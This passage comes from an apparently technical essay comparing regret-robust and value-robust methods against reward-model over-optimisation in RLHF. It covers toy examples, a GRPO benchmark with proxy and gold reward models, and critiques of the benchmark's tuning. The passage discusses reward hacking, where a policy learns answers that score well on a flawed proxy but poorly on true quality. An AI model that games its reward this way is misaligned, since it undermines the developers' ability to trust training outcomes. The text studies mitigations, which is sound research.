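The level can also stop falling because further hedging is too expensive. Lowering it slightly means giving every hedged answer a little more probability, at a cost proportional to how far that answer's score is below the top. Once these gaps add up to more than δ, hedging no longer pays. With scores of 3, 2, 2 and 2 and δ = 2, the gaps add up to 3, so the regret-robust policy always gives the first answer. The value-robust policy gives each answer a quarter of the time, at a price of 0.75. A prompt with many similar answers can therefore make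 the value-robust policy spread itself very thinly. (This is also a case of unchosen options changing a decision. With only the answers scored 3 and 2, the regret-robust policy would hedge. Adding two more answers scored 2, neither of which it uses, makes it stop.)

### When the proxy ranks answers correctly

Wang and colleagues proved that if the true rewards put the answers in the same order as the proxy, the regret-robust policy has at least as high a true average as the value-robust one. Number the answers from the highest proxy score down, and let $t_j$ be the true reward of answer j. Let $P_j$ be the probability that the regret-robust policy gives one of the top j answers, and $Q_j$ the same for the value-robust policy. The difference between their true averages is

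$$\sum_{j=1}^{n-1} (P_j - Q_j)(t_j - t_{j+1}).$$

The main step is to show that $P_j \ge Q_j$ for every $j$. This holds because the value-robust policy spreads its probability equally over at least as many answers. If the ranking is correct, every $t_j - t_{j+1}$ is zero or more, so the whole sum is too. In the example, only the first term contributes, and the difference is $0.25\,(t_1 - t_2)$.

But if the ranking is correct, over-optimisation cannot occur in this problem, and the nominal policy is better still because it always gives the best answer. The theorem shows that regret robustness gives up less reward when protection is unnecessary. It does not show which method is better when the proxy ranks the answers incorrectly.

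If the second answer is really better than the first, the difference changes sign:

| True rewards | Nominal | Regret-robust | Value-robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 2, 0), as scored | 3 | 2.75 | 2.5 |
| (5, 2, 0), first answer underrated | 5 | 4.25 | 3.5 |
| (1, 2, 0), first answer overrated | 1 | 1.25 | 1.5 |
| (3, 4, 0), second answer underrated | 3 | 3.25 | 3.5 |

The regret-robust policy comes second in every row. In the last two rows it recovers only half as much true value as the value-robust policy, but it never falls more than 0.75 short of the best answer.

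Another argument in the paper requires only that the true rewards lie in the uncertainty set. In simplified form, the value-robust policy's regret is at most 2δ times the largest probability that the truly best policy gives to any answer. The bound for the regret-robust policy replaces that probability with the largest difference in any answer's probability between the best policy and its plausible rivals. Suppose the reference policy gives its most common answer 60% of the time, and training can change each probability by at most 0.05. The upper bounds are then 1.3δ for the value-robust policy and 0.2δ for the regret-robust policy. The regret-robust policy thus has the smaller bound when policies stay close together, although a smaller bound does not guarantee less regret. If training can change the policy freely, both bounds can be as large as 2δ.

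### The shape of the set matters more than the rule

Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, describes a planner who can divide a population between two treatments, A and B. The average benefit of each lies in a known range, from $L_A$ to $U_A$ and from $L_B$ to $U_B$, and the ranges overlap. The worst-case value rule gives everybody the treatment with the higher lower limit. The regret rule divides the population, and gives B to the fraction

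$$\frac{U_B - L_A}{(U_B - L_A) + (U_A - L_B)}.$$

If each of the scores 3, 2 and 0 could be wrong by up to 1, independently of the others, the first answer is worth between 2 and 4 and the second between 1 and 3. The third is worth at most 1, so it is never the best. The value-robust policy now always gives the first answer, and its price of robustness is zero. The regret-robust policy gives the second answer (3 − 2)/(1 + 3) = 25% of the time, as before. Wang and colleagues prove that separate errors of up to δ on every score lead to the same regret-robust policy as a total error of 2δ.

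So with intervals, the value-robust policy is the less cautious of the two, and it does better when the ranking is correct. The theorem's conclusion depends on the adversary having one budget for all the answers, which makes spreading probability across them safer. Wang and colleagues chose the shared budget partly for convenience, because they can then calculate the correction for an answer from that answer's own probability.

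The shared budget also does not depend on the reference policy. In the earlier example with three answers, the only error is a score of 2 for a rare, worthless answer, so the total error is 2 and the set with δ = 2 contains the true rewards. The regret-robust policy gives the worthless answer 75% of the time and has a true average reward of 0.25, while the value-robust policy averages 0.5. Both beat the nominal policy, which averages 0, but the reference policy averages 0.735 without any training. Neither robust method can take into account how rarely the reference policy gave the overrated answer.

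### The 2026 benchmark

Listing every possible answer during training is impossible, so Wang and colleagues built their method on GRPO, a common algorithm that uses samples. For each prompt, GRPO generates a group of answers (16 in this experiment) and scores them with the reward model. It subtracts the group's average from each score, divides by the group's standard deviation, and makes answers with positive results more likely. PPO, an older algorithm, uses a second network to estimate the average.

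Differentiating the regret objective gives a bonus of δ to the answer with the highest uncovered score and leaves everything else the same. The *hard* version gives the whole bonus to one sampled answer. The *soft* version spreads it over the group, giving more to answers with higher uncovered scores. The *dynamic* version also increases δ as the policy moves away from the reference policy, since the reward model is probably less accurate there. Differentiating the value objective instead gives a penalty of δ on the most probable answer.

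The policy was Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, which has about half a billion parameters. The proxy was a reward model with 184 million parameters, and a separate, larger reward model provided the gold reward. The two reward models agreed on 85.7% of 5,000 test pairs. Each method ran for 300 updates with five random seeds and no KL penalty. For each method, the table gives the highest gold reward reached, as a gain over the untrained policy, and the proxy gain and KL divergence at that point.

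| Method | Peak gold gain | Proxy gain | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regret-robust, soft and dynamic | 1.43 | 2.53 | 32.5 |
| GRPO | 1.27 | 2.80 | 38.8 |
| PPO | 1.20 | 2.35 | 27.2 |
| Regret-robust, hard | 1.17 | 2.42 | 29.1 |
| Ensemble with a variance penalty | 1.00 | 2.66 | 36.2 |
| Ensemble mean | 0.94 | 2.55 | 33.3 |
| Value-robust | 0.79 | 2.55 | 33.3 |

Compared with GRPO at its peak, the soft regret method scored 0.27 lower on proxy reward but 0.16 higher on gold reward. The value-robust method scored 0.25 lower on proxy reward and 0.48 lower on gold reward. Two other methods, one that discourages unfamiliar answers and one that changes how the reward model represents them, reached gold rewards of 0.96 and 0.87. Every protective method except soft regret therefore did worse on gold reward than both unprotected algorithms.

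### Why the value-robust method did badly

Wang and colleagues attribute the result to excessive pessimism. The small examples partly support this, because the value-robust policy spreads its probability widely even when one answer scores clearly higher on the proxy. But excessive pessimism alone should have kept the policy closer to the reference policy or reduced its gain on the proxy. The value-robust policy moved about as far from the reference as the soft regret policy and gained as much on the proxy. It seems to have found answers that scored well on the proxy but not with the gold evaluator.

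One possible reason is that penalising the most probable answer in each group pushes the policy towards less likely ones, where the reward model has probably had less relevant training data. The penalty may also have weakened the effect of differences between the other answers' scores. The default budget for the robust methods was 40. If 16 scores have a standard deviation of 1, subtracting 40 from one of them raises the standard deviation to 9.7. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so a one-point difference between two of the other answers has only about a tenth of its usual effect. The policy would then learn mostly to avoid its most probable answer, and very little about which of the others is best.

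A bonus of 40 on a single answer outweighs the other scores in the same way, which may be why the hard regret method also did worse than GRPO. The regret method did less damage, perhaps because the bonus tends to go to an answer with a high score.

The soft method largely avoids this problem, but its bonus may often be too small to matter. For a group of two equally scored answers, with the budget scaled down to 5 to match the smaller group, the paper's formula gives each answer a bonus of 2.5 if they are equally likely. If one is a thousand times as likely as the other, neither gets more than 0.01. The likelihoods of complete answers of up to 128 tokens can easily differ by more than a factor of a thousand. If the code follows the formula, the soft method may have been close to plain GRPO for much of the training, and part of its lead over GRPO would need another explanation.

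### How far to trust the ranking

One possible explanation is that Wang and colleagues tuned the regret method more than the others. They tried at least 35 combinations of settings for it and describe no similar search for the others. They used the gold evaluator for this tuning, so luck probably raised the winning combination's score, as it did for the best budget in the Italian power study. They never used the gold evaluator to update the policy directly, but it also labelled the 20,000 comparisons used to fine-tune the proxy. Developers who have only human judgements could not tune so freely.

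The main comparison also changes several things at once, because the method that scored 1.43 had a soft bonus and a dynamic budget as well as a regret objective. The hard version is probably a closer match for the value-robust method, and the gap between those two is 0.38 instead of 0.64. That comparison may also be unfair if both used the same budget, because the two methods respond so differently to δ. With scores of 3, 2 and 0 and a budget of 2, one method loses 0.25 and the other loses 0.5. A better test would tune each budget separately and compare the methods at the same price of robustness.

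The ensembles were at a disadvantage too. They combined five small reward models with different designs, while most of the other methods used the larger proxy. They also had no KL penalty, although Coste and colleagues' ensembles had needed a small one. Leaving out the penalty allows a clean comparison of reward corrections, but the benchmark therefore does not show whether regret robustness beats a KL penalty, the most common form of protection, or adds anything to it.

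The advantage of regret robustness also depends on the proxy. When Wang and colleagues used a larger reward model that agreed with the gold evaluator on 95.2% of pairs, the methods performed much more similarly. With a proxy that agreed on only 73.6%, over-optimisation was more severe and the methods differed more. All these tests used the same small policy and learned evaluator. A much larger policy might exploit errors that this one could not, including errors in the gold evaluator.

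### Results on the side of worst-case value

Other recent work has had more success with worst-case value, using sets that allow larger errors for unusual answers. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applies this idea to best-of-n sampling by subtracting a penalty from each answer's score. The penalty is small for answers typical of the model and large for atypical ones. If it is always at least as large as the reward model's overestimate, the corrected score is a lower bound on the true reward. The paper presents this as a way to reduce reward hacking and tests it on three sets of mathematics and reasoning problems, training the penalty on only one of them.

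Such a set would solve the example with the rare, worthless answer. Suppose the developer accepts the scores of the two common answers but allows the rare one to be worth anything between 0 and 2. The value-robust policy always gives the good answer and has a true average of 1. The regret-robust policy gives the rare answer half the time, in case it is as good as its score, and has a true average of 0.5. If the rare answer were worth 2, the regret-robust policy would average 1.5 and the value-robust one would still average 1.

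Hahami and colleagues reach a similar view of ensembles. They consider the minimum score appropriate when the reward model could be arbitrarily wrong in some direction. In other cases, the minimum discards all the information in the ensemble except its lowest score, and they suggest this is why Eisenstein and colleagues found that the minimum could do worse than the mean.
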